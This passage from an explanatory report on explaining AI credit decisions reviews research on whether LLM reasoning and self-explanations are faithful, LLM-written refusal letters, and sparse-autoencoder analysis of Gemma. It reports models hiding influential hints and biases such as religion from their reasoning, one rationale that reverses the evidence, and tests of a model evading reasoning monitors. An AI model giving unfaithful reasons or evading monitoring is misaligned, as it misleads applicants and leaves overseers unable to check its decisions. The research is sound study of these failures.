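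Most of that information, however, could also be obtained from another model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for other families it fell by less. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from what any capable model would say about the case. The remainder was small but consistent, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own criteria that another model's explanations lack.

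Some explanations misled the predictors. All five guessed wrong after reading the explanation in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved. On the census data, explanations misled the predictors more often when the two people differed in education or occupation than when they differed in sex or race, so the failures there look more like trouble describing a complicated rule than like concealment.

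*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run of this kind of test is not definitive evidence about faithfulness, because an LLM's output varies, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Mayne and colleagues checked the effect of varying output on two models. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have scored 78%, but the measured score was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

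### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many researchers treat chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought present it as a way to make models interpretable. The best-known evidence against this view comes from experiments with planted hints.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added features to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning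 only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was 79% for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% for those that cited a Stanford professor, and 36% for those that said the model had given this answer before.

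These percentages depend partly on how the experiment is run and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, almost twice its result in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Judging the same replies differently raised the overall rate in Young's experiment from 70% to 83%. Some models may also have switched to the suggested answer by chance.

Young's most useful result for a lender is that a keyword search found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers, which are what users normally read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer naturally omits much of the reasoning behind it. Either way, a bank that files the answer and discards the reasoning loses most of the references to the hint.

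### An unmentioned factor in loan decisions

Most loan applications contain nothing like a Stanford professor's opinion. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. An LLM read a sample of the applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, a program wrote two versions of every application, and the model under test reasoned about each version before approving or refusing it. They reported a factor if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

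Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often, by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and usually did not cite sex. Two versions of Gemma 3 favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

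The reasoning in this pair may well have produced the decisions. Deleting the sentences about debt might have changed the verdict, in which case the reasoning would have passed a test of whether it affected the decision. But it didn't explain why the model treated the same debt ratio as worse in one application than in the other. A refusal letter based on this reasoning would say that the applicant's debts were too high, and neither the letter nor the reasoning would reveal that an otherwise identical applicant had been approved.

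These effects are small, so the unmentioned factors decided only a few percent of cases. The edits sometimes changed more than the intended factor. The favoured groups also differ from those GPT-4 Turbo favoured in the 2024 mortgage experiment, so the direction of the effects may not carry over to other prompts or models. Mentioning a factor doesn't make the reasoning faithful either. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count that as a mention, even if the background still affected the outcome.

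Training a model to reason did not help in the one comparison made. The reasoning model QwQ-32B left as many factors unmentioned as a conventional model from the same family.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Counting an omission as unfaithfulness is a strict standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint experiments is incompleteness. Reasoning can be accurate and still leave out a factor, just as a credit refusal letter that lists four reasons may leave out a fifth. This defence is weaker when the omitted factor changed the decision.

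METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a stronger defence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that the hints in Anthropic's experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It gave three models maths problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, and made some of the clues hard to decode. A clue counted as requiring written reasoning if the model almost never decoded it when it had to answer immediately.

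METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with such clues, in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of decoding it. Even with easy clues, another LLM could nearly always detect from the reasoning whether the model had used a clue or solved the problem itself. But METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this prompt may have made them more likely to reveal that they had used one.

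If an LLM projects a company's cash flow over five years and compares it with the loan repayments, it probably has to write down the intermediate figures, which an analyst can check. A yes-or-no decision on a consumer loan may not need any written steps. The models in the December study by AlMarri and colleagues gave their estimates with no written reasoning. A model can also react to a name, a religion or a formal tone without writing anything down, so the factors a lender most needs to know about are among the easiest to leave out of its explanation.

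A model's use of a clue is also harder to detect in lending than in maths. A model that uses a clue to answer a hard maths problem without solving it cannot easily write a convincing solution, so its argument will have a gap. Almost any loan application contains something that would justify either approval or refusal, so a reader would see no gap in the model's reasoning.

Newer models may need written reasoning less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitors learn less from the model's reasoning than from its predecessor's, and that the model has more control over what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which a bank would not do. But according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete far more tasks without any chain of thought. Anthropic's tests still find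 unfaithful reasoning in its recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. None of the three leading US developers publishes results for all three types of failure, and developers are reluctant to release the raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train on it. A bank that rents a model may therefore have no complete record of its reasoning to file.

A lender can still test how far to rely on the reasoning it receives by having the model decide a few hundred past applications again without reasoning first. If the decisions hardly change, the model did not need the reasoning, and the lender should treat it like a reason given afterwards. If they do change, the lender can alter a step in the reasoning, such as changing "debts are too high" to "debts are manageable", and check whether the decision changes to match. Lanham, Chen and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning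 of Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks, so a result for business loans is weak evidence about credit cards. Reasoning that passes this test can still omit religion or tone, as Claude Sonnet 4's did, so the lender also needs to test paired applications that differ only in those factors.

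## Turning attributions into written reasons

An LLM that explains its own decision can leave out a factor that changed the outcome, so several research groups use the LLM only to put attributions into words. Another model scores the applicant, and SHAP or LIME computes the attributions. This suits lenders that already score applicants with boosted trees and want explanations that are easier to read than a column of numbers. The written explanation is faithful only if the attributions accurately reflect how the scoring model reached its score and the LLM's text reports them correctly.

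### From numbers to a letter

For the applicant with high debts and a past default, the process would run as follows:

1. The scoring model returns a risk of 0.60, which is above the lender's cut-off.
2. SHAP divides the gap from the baseline risk of 0.10, crediting 0.30 to the default and 0.20 to the debts.
3. A program sorts the attributions, keeps the largest few and inserts them into a prompt, for example as "past default: increases risk (+0.30)".
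4. The LLM writes the reason: "We refused your application mainly because of a past default. Your debts are also high for your income."

Pratama and Tseng built a system like this on top of their stacked ensemble. Simonae, Marcon and Casanova built one for shop credit in Brazil (*Bridging AI and Ethics*). In *White Box Finance*, Azeez and Tontoye combined SHAP values with GPT-4 and compared the result with rule-based explanations.

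The third step discards information. Pratama and Tseng passed only the top four factors to the LLM, which on average made up 72% of the total size of an applicant's attributions. Some loss is unavoidable because a letter has to be short, but the LLM cannot mention a factor it wasn't given.

The fourth step can add information that nobody computed. Simonae and colleagues instruct their LLM to merge the SHAP and LIME results into one account, avoid jargon, and give personal recommendations based on the negative factors. The recommendations are risky because an LLM given "+0.20" beside debts could easily write that clearing them would lower the applicant's risk by 20 percentage points. The true figure for this applicant is 30 points. A lender that wants to give advice should therefore compute a counterfactual and include it in the prompt.

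### Copying a ranking and guessing one

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLMs repeat attributions and how well they explain predictions without them. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They ranked the features behind each prediction by coefficient times value for the logistic regression and by SHAP for XGBoost. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 test loans, split equally among correct and incorrect predictions of default and of repayment.

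In the copying test, the prompt contained the full ranking and an instruction to return the names in the same order. Only one of the 3,000 outputs (three LLMs, two scoring models and 500 loans) contained an error. Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years". In a real letter, that error would imply that the applicant had missed a payment very recently, but a program that compares each name with the list would catch it.

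This is a very easy test. The prompt told the LLMs not to explain anything, and they returned bare lists of names. The prompt also omitted the direction of each feature's effect, so the LLMs could not get a direction wrong. An ordinary program could print the same list without errors. The test shows that these LLMs can follow a strict copying instruction, which a letter writer needs to do, but it provides no evidence about their prose. Geng and colleagues also point out that they did not shuffle the ranking or add decoy features to see whether an LLM would override a list that looked wrong.

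In the guessing test, each LLM received the applicant's data and predicted risk, but no ranking, and had to name the four features that had contributed most. The LLM was explaining another model's prediction rather than its own. The table shows the average share of the true top four that each LLM named, first without examples and then with two examples of other borrowers and their correct top four.

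| | Logistic regression: no examples | Logistic regression: two examples | XGBoost: no examples | XGBoost: two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 4/24, or 0.17. Three of the six results without examples are below that. For the logistic regression, Claude named none of the true top four for 76% of the borrowers, while random picks would miss all four only 46% of the time.

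An LLM scores below chance only if it prefers features that the scoring model ranks low. Geng and colleagues think the LLMs relied on general knowledge of credit risk, and a sample ranking in their appendix suggests how that could mislead an LLM. It places the borrower's region 8th, above the debt-to-income ratio (11th), the share of credit in use (16th) and past delinquencies (21st). A credit analyst might name any of the last three among the main reasons for a refusal. An LLM that named debts and delinquencies for this borrower would give a plausible explanation that had little to do with the model's decision.

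However, the scores probably exaggerate the failure. The top two features in the sample ranking are the "highest" and "lowest" FICO credit score, the two ends of a range only four points wide. An LLM that sensibly named the credit score once could match at most three of the four reasons. Merging the two features, as lenders can do before computing attributions, would make the test fairer.

The improvement from giving the LLM two examples is also hard to interpret. The low-risk example for the logistic regression lists annual income, the two FICO scores and the loan's sub-grade, which are also the top four features in the sample ranking. An LLM could therefore have scored well on some borrowers by copying the features from the example. Geng and colleagues could check this by giving every borrower the list from one of the examples and measuring how often it is right. Even with the examples,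 only 21 of 3,000 lists contained all four correct features.

A lender has to supply the LLM with the attributions, because an LLM given only the application and the score has no access to how the scoring model produced that score.

### A rationale that reversed the evidence

Pratama and Tseng supplied the attributions, with their signs, and asked for prose. They then audited one rationale, written by Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant was 34, rented their home, earned 92,000 dollars a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The ensemble predicted a 94% risk of default.

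The written explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and "home ownership status", and further risk to the venture loan, but left out the size of the loan.

| Factor | Attribution | Effect on risk in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
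| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The loan amount's attribution was nearly three times as large as the next factor's, and a loan equal to a full year's income is an obvious reason for concern. Phi-2 named four factors and reversed the direction of three. The prompt included age in the applicant's profile but not in its list of four drivers.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that Phi-2's general associations about credit overrode the attributions. This explanation fits the venture loan, which most people would consider risky, but not the income. A model that associated high incomes with safe borrowers would have written that an income of 92,000 dollars lowered the risk. Pratama and Tseng also blame the income attribution's sign, which varies between applicants, but the prompt stated the direction for this applicant.

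A simpler explanation is that the word "HIGH" in the prompt led Phi-2 to present every factor it mentioned as a cause of high risk. Running the same prompt for a safe applicant would test this. If Phi-2 then presented every factor as lowering the risk, the problem would come from the risk label and not from what Phi-2 learned about credit. The lender could reduce the problem by giving Phi-2 only the factors that raised the risk.

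The prompt also required Phi-2 to explain how the case compared with typical patterns, but the only general information it included was the names of the most important and most sensitive features. Phi-2 therefore invented a comparison, writing that the applicant resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership, although it had no data on any other case.

Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that a single case gives no failure rate, and they propose scoring several hundred rationales next. Phi-2 dates from 2023 and is tiny by current standards, and a leading model would probably follow the signs far more often. But some lenders will want a small model that runs on their own hardware, as Pratama and Tseng did, to keep the cost per application low. The case does show that careful prompting is not enough, since the prompt stated the directions explicitly. Phi-2 was also set to choose the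 most likely token at every step, so it would write the same wrong rationale every time.

### Checking the text before it goes out

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on the finished text:

- **Membership.** Every factor in the text must be on the list that the prompt supplied.
- **Direction.** Whenever the text presents a factor as raising or lowering the risk, the attribution must have the matching sign.
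- **Coverage.** The text must mention the factor with the largest attribution.

If the text fails any of the three checks, the system discards it and sends a fixed template filled in with the top factors. The audited rationale fails all three because it names age, reverses the direction of three factors and omits the loan amount.

The checks are hard to automate. A program has to work out which feature a phrase refers to, and "home ownership status" could refer to either of two columns in this dataset, one for renting and one for owning outright. It also has to recognise that "despite their solid income" means income lowered the risk. A lender could use a second LLM to extract the factors and their directions, but that LLM can make mistakes too. The lender could also ask the LLM that writes the reasons to return the factors and directions as a structured list alongside its prose, but the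 list and the prose might not match.

Text that passes the checks can still mislead. "Clearing your debts would cut your risk by 20 points" is false for the applicant in the worked example, but it names a supplied factor, gives the right direction and could appear in a letter that covers the main reason. The checks also compare the text only with the attributions. If the attributions give weight to the loan grade and omit the past default behind it, as they may in this ensemble, a letter that repeats them will pass. Pratama and Tseng therefore describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

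Simonae and colleagues apply their safeguard earlier, calling the LLM only when the explanation of the individual decision agrees with the model's overall pattern of feature importance. This avoids confident prose about doubtful attributions, but it could deny an explanation to applicants refused for unusual reasons, who may need one most. It would also miss cases where the LLM reverses the direction of a feature's effect, since the check runs before the LLM writes anything. Their fidelity measure would also miss this error, because it tests the attributions rather than the sentences, by recording how much the scoring model's performance drops without the features that SHAP or LIME picked.

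If the template is safe enough to be the fallback, a lender may not need an LLM for refusal letters. A model with 24 features needs at most 24 sentences for the reasons that raised the risk, and a compliance officer could approve them all in an afternoon, so the template looks like the better choice. An LLM is more useful when a customer asks a follow-up question or a loan officer wants a summary of a complicated file. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025), a research note on two trials of LLMs for consumer guidance, reports that LLMs seem to simplify financial concepts accurately. It adds that testing their output thoroughly takes human experts as well as automated checks, which reduces the saving from using an LLM.

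### What applicants do with an explanation

Even a letter that describes the model's decision perfectly may not help the applicant. One reason to explain a refusal is to let the applicant spot and challenge a mistake. In *Credit where credit is due*, another FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations helped 8,860 British adults do this.

Each participant judged five invented credit decisions as if they were the applicant, and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers had built a small decision tree from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were refusals, each with a different error:

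- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's record included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. Participants could see the mismatch in the tables.
- **Reliance on one feature.** The tree refused an applicant because of debt collection accounts alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- **A missing feature.** The tree ignored an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations, each presented as a table. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third added averages and data sources to that list, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows the approximate percentage of participants who judged correctly,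 and the percentage who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| | All data | Features used | Features used, with averages and sources | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| A missing feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

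Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people slightly when the record was wrong, but hurt them considerably when its logic had either of the two flaws. When the decision tree ignored the applicant's income, 69% of the people who saw the exact rule accepted the refusal. People who saw more of the algorithm's logic performed worse but felt more confident. Of those who saw the rule, 78% considered the information sufficient, compared with 62% of those who saw the plain list of data.

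Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it made sense. The last two groups saw the same table except for the rule, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12 points on one flaw and 5 on the other, which supports this explanation. Some of the remaining difference may have arisen because only the list of all data showed the ignored income beside the average for past applicants, which would have made £280,000 stand out. Adding that row to the other tables would show how much it mattered.

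Every group in the experiment received some explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations are better than none. The errors in the tree's logic are errors only by the researchers' own predictions, and a cautious lender might well refuse someone with recent debt collection accounts whatever they earn. The participants also had no loan of their own at stake. Still, the result complicates the search for faithful explanations, because the rule described exactly how the tree reached its decision but left people least able to recognise a bad decision. A refusal letter may need to list important facts that the model ignored as well as the ones it used.

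### Trust in robo-advice

Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, included a group that received no explanation. They studied robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments or insurance online, in the French life insurance market. European law requires such a service to explain a recommendation in terms of the client's characteristics, so that the client can make an informed decision.

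The researchers interviewed ordinary users and regulators about what an explanation should contain. They then built a simplified robo-adviser and tested it in a large experiment, with explanations that were either mostly text, which they called "dialogic", or mostly graphics. Explanations based on the client's features improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. The dialogic version increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

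That last result is the most relevant to LLM-written reasons, because they are also text. If fluent text raises trust whether or not the recommendation is good, improving an LLM's style could make its errors more harmful. Pratama and Tseng similarly think their own audited case would pass a casual review because it reads so well.

Firms nevertheless have a commercial reason to add explanations. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants used an algorithmic adviser for two weeks and then decided how much they would pay for it. They offered more when it came with a general account of how it worked (p = 0.015) or with information about its performance (p = 0.006) than when it came with no explanation. Listing the features behind each recommendation had a weaker effect (p = 0.057). A firm that judges explanations by what customers will pay could therefore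 adopt ones that don't improve anybody's decisions. Jonaityte (2026), in *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice*, reviews the wider evidence and criticises the common assumption that more transparency always raises trust and improves outcomes.

### Loan officers who review a model's advice

Loan officers see many decisions and know more about credit than applicants do, but the evidence is mixed on whether they use explanations better. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* describes the research on feature-based explanations as inconclusive on whether they make people more accurate or reduce over-reliance, the tendency to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong.

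Cau and Spano ran two controlled experiments, one on loan approvals and one on job applications. They compared explanations of individual predictions with explanations of the whole model, and measured accuracy and over-reliance. In both experiments, the strongest predictor of these outcomes was the AI's confidence, not the type of explanation. If a bank displays "94% risk" above a written rationale, the number may influence its staff more than the reasons do. This is a practical concern because the risks predicted by Pratama and Tseng's ensemble did not match actual default rates closely enough to meet the standard the researchers had set.

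Encouraging loan officers to question the AI's advice may work better. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers who were encouraged to do this made fairer and more accurate decisions. This fits the FCA result, where people who saw the decision rule seem to have stopped questioning whether it was sensible.

A bank can test its own explanations in the same way. It could add a few dozen refusals with known errors to the officers' normal work, some caused by wrong data, some by a flaw in the model, and some with a reversed reason like those in the audited rationale. One group of officers would see LLM-written text, another the fixed template, another the attributions alone, and the last only the application and the score. The bank would count how many errors each group caught and how many sound decisions it overturned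 before asking the officers which version they preferred.

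## Reading the concepts active inside the model

The methods described so far either change a model's inputs and study its outputs, or ask the model for its reasons. A firm that has the model's weights can also examine the model's internal activity. This might reveal a factor that a written reason leaves out, but only if someone can translate the activity into concepts. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small added network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive.

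### Why single neurons are hard to read

A token's vector contains several thousand numbers, called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to find one that tracks only debts or only missed payments.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret, and the standard explanation is superposition. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a direction, which is a mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap. Google's Gemma-2-9B, for example, uses vectors of 3,584 numbers for everything from bond yields to recipes. The overlap causes little interference because only a few concepts matter at any one point in a text, but it means that a single neuron's activity doesn't show which concept is present.

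### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the model's vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

$$z = f(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is the activation of one internal feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that internal feature's direction in the model. Engineers run a large body of text through the model, record the vectors at one layer, and train the SAE to minimise

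$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active internal features, and a larger $\lambda$ favors fewer active features at the expense of reconstruction accuracy. Some versions add up the sizes of the activations instead. The LLM's weights stay fixed while the SAE is trained.

An SAE can reconstruct a vector well with few active internal features and still identify the wrong concepts. Suppose a model has two neurons, and "high debts" has the direction (1, 0), "missed payment" has (0, 1) and "job loss" has (0.71, 0.71). The vector (0.71, 0.71) could then mean either a job loss or high debts together with a missed payment. Both readings reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty favours the first because it needs only one internal feature. If the application describes high debts and a missed payment, the SAE's output will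 wrongly indicate a job loss.

### Labels, contributions and steering

An SAE labels the internal features it finds only with numbers. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and having another LLM summarise what they share. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) also tried making the model name its own features. They boosted one feature at the letter X in a prompt about the meaning of the word "X" and recorded the definition the model produced.

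Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started with 46 economic topics, such as leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion, and looked for features inside Gemma-2-9B that matched them. They used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) from Google DeepMind that turns the vectors at layer 20 into 131,072 features, most of them unrelated to finance. They had GPT write short phrases about each topic in the style of a financial journalist, then assigned features to the topic whose phrases activated them most strongly and selectively. They dropped features that responded only weakly or to many topics, which left 7,278, or 5.6% of the total.

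An active internal feature may still have no effect on the answer, so Chen and colleagues also measure contributions. For a forecast that is either "increase" or "decrease", let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The contribution of internal feature $j$ is

$$c_j = \sum_{s} z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens of the text. Each term multiplies the activation by the sensitivity of the answer to it. If an internal feature has an activation of 5 at one word, with a sensitivity of −0.1, and 2 at another, with a sensitivity of +0.05, its contribution is −0.4. This lowers the odds of "increase" against "decrease" by about a third. The formula assumes that the sensitivity stays the same as the activation changes, which is only an approximation in a network with many layers still to run.

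Steering tests an internal feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector, $x + \alpha d_j$, and letting the remaining layers run as usual. When Chen and colleagues steered Gemma towards derivatives and asked for any three economic concepts, it produced words such as "option" and "straddle". Steering towards the other topics gave similarly fitting words. This is reasonable evidence that the features' labels match the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that Gemma uses the concepts in its forecasts, because a feature that only makes the word "option" more likely could produce the same result.

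Activation patching does not require an SAE. An engineer could run the model on a loan application with debts at 38% of income, run it again with debts at 30%, and copy one vector from the second run into the first. If the predicted risk falls, that vector carries information about debts that the model uses. Tatsat and Shater applied patching to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that components in layers 8 and 10 contributed most to correct answers to simple financial prompts. But in their example, the two prompts differ only in whether the stock price will "increase" or "decrease". The patching may have located where GPT-2 processes that word rather than where it connects revenue with stock prices.

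### What drove Gemma's economic forecasts

Chen and colleagues showed Gemma *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether the news would raise or lower each of 14 economic quantities. Gemma answered with a single letter. For each article, only the name of the quantity changed, so differences in internal activity came from the question.

One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a client for its exchange-traded fund services and was cutting about 200 jobs. The topic that stood out most was passive investing when the question was about the S&P 500, and human resources when it was about employment. Contributions across the whole sample also look sensible. Corporate finance topics made up 61% of the total for forecasts of business investment, compared with 30% for forecasts of consumption.

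These percentages cover only the 7,278 labelled internal features. They leave out any effect on the forecast from other features or from anything the SAE's reconstruction lost. A more complete account would also report how much of the forecast the labelled features explain together.

### Comparing the scan with Gemma's stated reasons

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report a "stark disconnect" between internal contributions and self-explanations. Their results show something milder. They made the comparison as follows:

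1. In a separate prompt, Gemma received the same article with a numbered list of topics. It had to choose the relevant ones, give them weights that added up to 100, and make a forecast.
2. The researchers averaged these weights for each topic over the whole sample.
3. They averaged the internal contributions for each topic by month, took the absolute values, and averaged those over the sample.
4. For each of the 14 quantities, they computed the correlation between the two sets of averages across the 46 topics.

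The correlation was statistically significant for ten quantities, but not for state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate or the AAA bond rate. Chen and colleagues call the agreement partial in the body of the paper, but also "remarkable" for a model describing itself.

Neither description is much use for explaining single forecasts, because the comparison uses averages over more than twenty years of news. Gemma could describe its priorities correctly on average and still give the wrong reason for its forecast from a particular article, which would be a problem in credit, where a refused applicant needs the reason for one decision.

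The design could also produce disagreement even when the stated reasons are accurate. Suppose news about monetary policy pushes half of a month's forecasts for the Treasury bill rate strongly up and the other half strongly down. The contributions cancel out before the researchers take the absolute value, so the topic looks unimportant, while the stated weights are always positive and cannot cancel. Taking the absolute value for each article first would avoid this. The stated weights also come from a different prompt, and that may change which topics Gemma uses.

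Some of the agreement may be equally uninformative. Anyone would guess that GDP matters for consumption, so a model could name the right topics without access to its own workings. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, an unrelated model's explanation was nearly as helpful as the model's own. A stronger test, using a single article, would be to suppress a topic that Gemma weighted heavily, then suppress one that it left out but the scan ranked highly, and compare how much each change moved the forecast.

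### Asking for caution and steering towards it

Researchers who simulate investors often tell an LLM to be risk-averse and treat any change in its choices as the effect of risk aversion. Chen and colleagues compared this with steering. They asked Gemma to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. In one version, the prompt told it to be more risk-averse by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. In the other, the prompt stayed the same and they steered the model by gradually boosting one internal feature.

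Steering and prompting both moved Gemma towards Treasuries, but steering moved it smoothly and prompting moved it in jumps. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, also moved in jumps when the instruction changed in steps as small as one percentage point. Telling Gemma to be 100% more risk-averse also changed the activity of other topics in the model, in one case about half as much as it changed the activity of risk aversion.

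In the next experiment, Gemma chose between two projects with identical risk. Project Alpha had a net present value of 12 million dollars and Project Beta 7 million, so Alpha was the better choice for any investor, however cautious. Steering never changed Gemma's choice of Alpha, but Gemma switched to Beta once the instruction to be risk-averse was strong enough. Its internal activity shifted from capital budgeting and the cost of capital to hedging and beta, a measure of how strongly a stock moves with the market. In a second test, an instruction about risk preferences led Gemma to get the relationship between interest rates and bond prices wrong. Steering did not cause this error.

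The change in choices is convincing, but the explanation for it is less so. The inferior project was called Beta, so the extra activity under that topic could reflect the project's name. The instruction may also have led Gemma to treat the smaller number as the cautious answer. Renaming the projects and swapping which one has the higher value would help separate these explanations.

The way side effects are compared also favours steering. Steering adds a single direction at the layer being measured, while an instruction affects every layer from the first. Steering may also have side effects in later layers, which the scan does not record. The label "risk aversion" is imprecise too, since the public database Neuronpedia describes the internal feature as "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

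The main lesson for lenders is that adding "be conservative" to a prompt template may change how the model weighs facts unrelated to risk, instead of making the cut-off stricter as intended. A bank can check for this without access to the model's weights by testing the prompt on two versions of a few applications, one plainly better than the other.

### Correcting a forecast and a trading signal

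Gemma's forecasts for the three-month Treasury bill rate had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professional forecasters, mostly because of 2008, when Gemma forecast a rise and the professionals forecast a fall. When Gemma was given a one-sentence description of a housing crisis, its explanation was that investors would rush into Treasury bills and push up the rate. But higher demand raises the price of a bill, which lowers its rate. The explanation also omitted the central bank.

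Chen and colleagues then boosted the internal feature most closely tied to quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds. Gemma now predicted a fall and mentioned rate cuts, and its forecasts closely followed the professionals' revisions. This shows that the feature can change the forecast, but not that the original error came from the feature being too weak, because the researchers knew the right answer when they chose what to boost. Boosting other features by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

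The new explanation is not independent evidence either, because the steering also affected the text that Gemma generated after its forecast. The central bank might have appeared in the explanation even if it had played no part in the forecast.

The second correction was meant to reduce Gemma's optimism. Gemma classified 2.1 million Reuters alerts about US companies from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad for the stock. It classified 67.6% of them as good, although only 48.7% of the returns were positive. Suppressing an internal feature for positive sentiment lowered the share gradually, to 58.4% at the strongest setting. An instruction to be less optimistic lowered it to 0.2% or less.

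The researchers tested each version with a portfolio that daily bought stocks with positive news and bet against those with negative news. Steering raised the annualised Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51, while the two most extreme prompt settings lowered it to 0.28 and 1.67. The improvement is modest, and the researchers tried six steering strengths on the same ten years of data. It probably came from steadier rather than larger returns, since the gap in average returns between positive and negative alerts narrowed from 1.89 to 1.72 percentage points at the strongest setting.

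### Labelled internal features against dense embeddings

Investors also feed news items to an LLM, take the vector it computes for each one, called an embedding, and train a simple statistical model to predict returns from these vectors. This can work well, but the numbers in the vectors have no readable meaning. Chen and colleagues replaced the embeddings with activations of the labelled internal features and compared the resulting portfolios.

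| | Dense embedding | 10 internal features | 50 internal features | All 7,278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, equal weights | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.84 | 5.22 |
| Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.99 |
| Correct direction | 50.90% | 50.92% | 51.14% | 51.45% |

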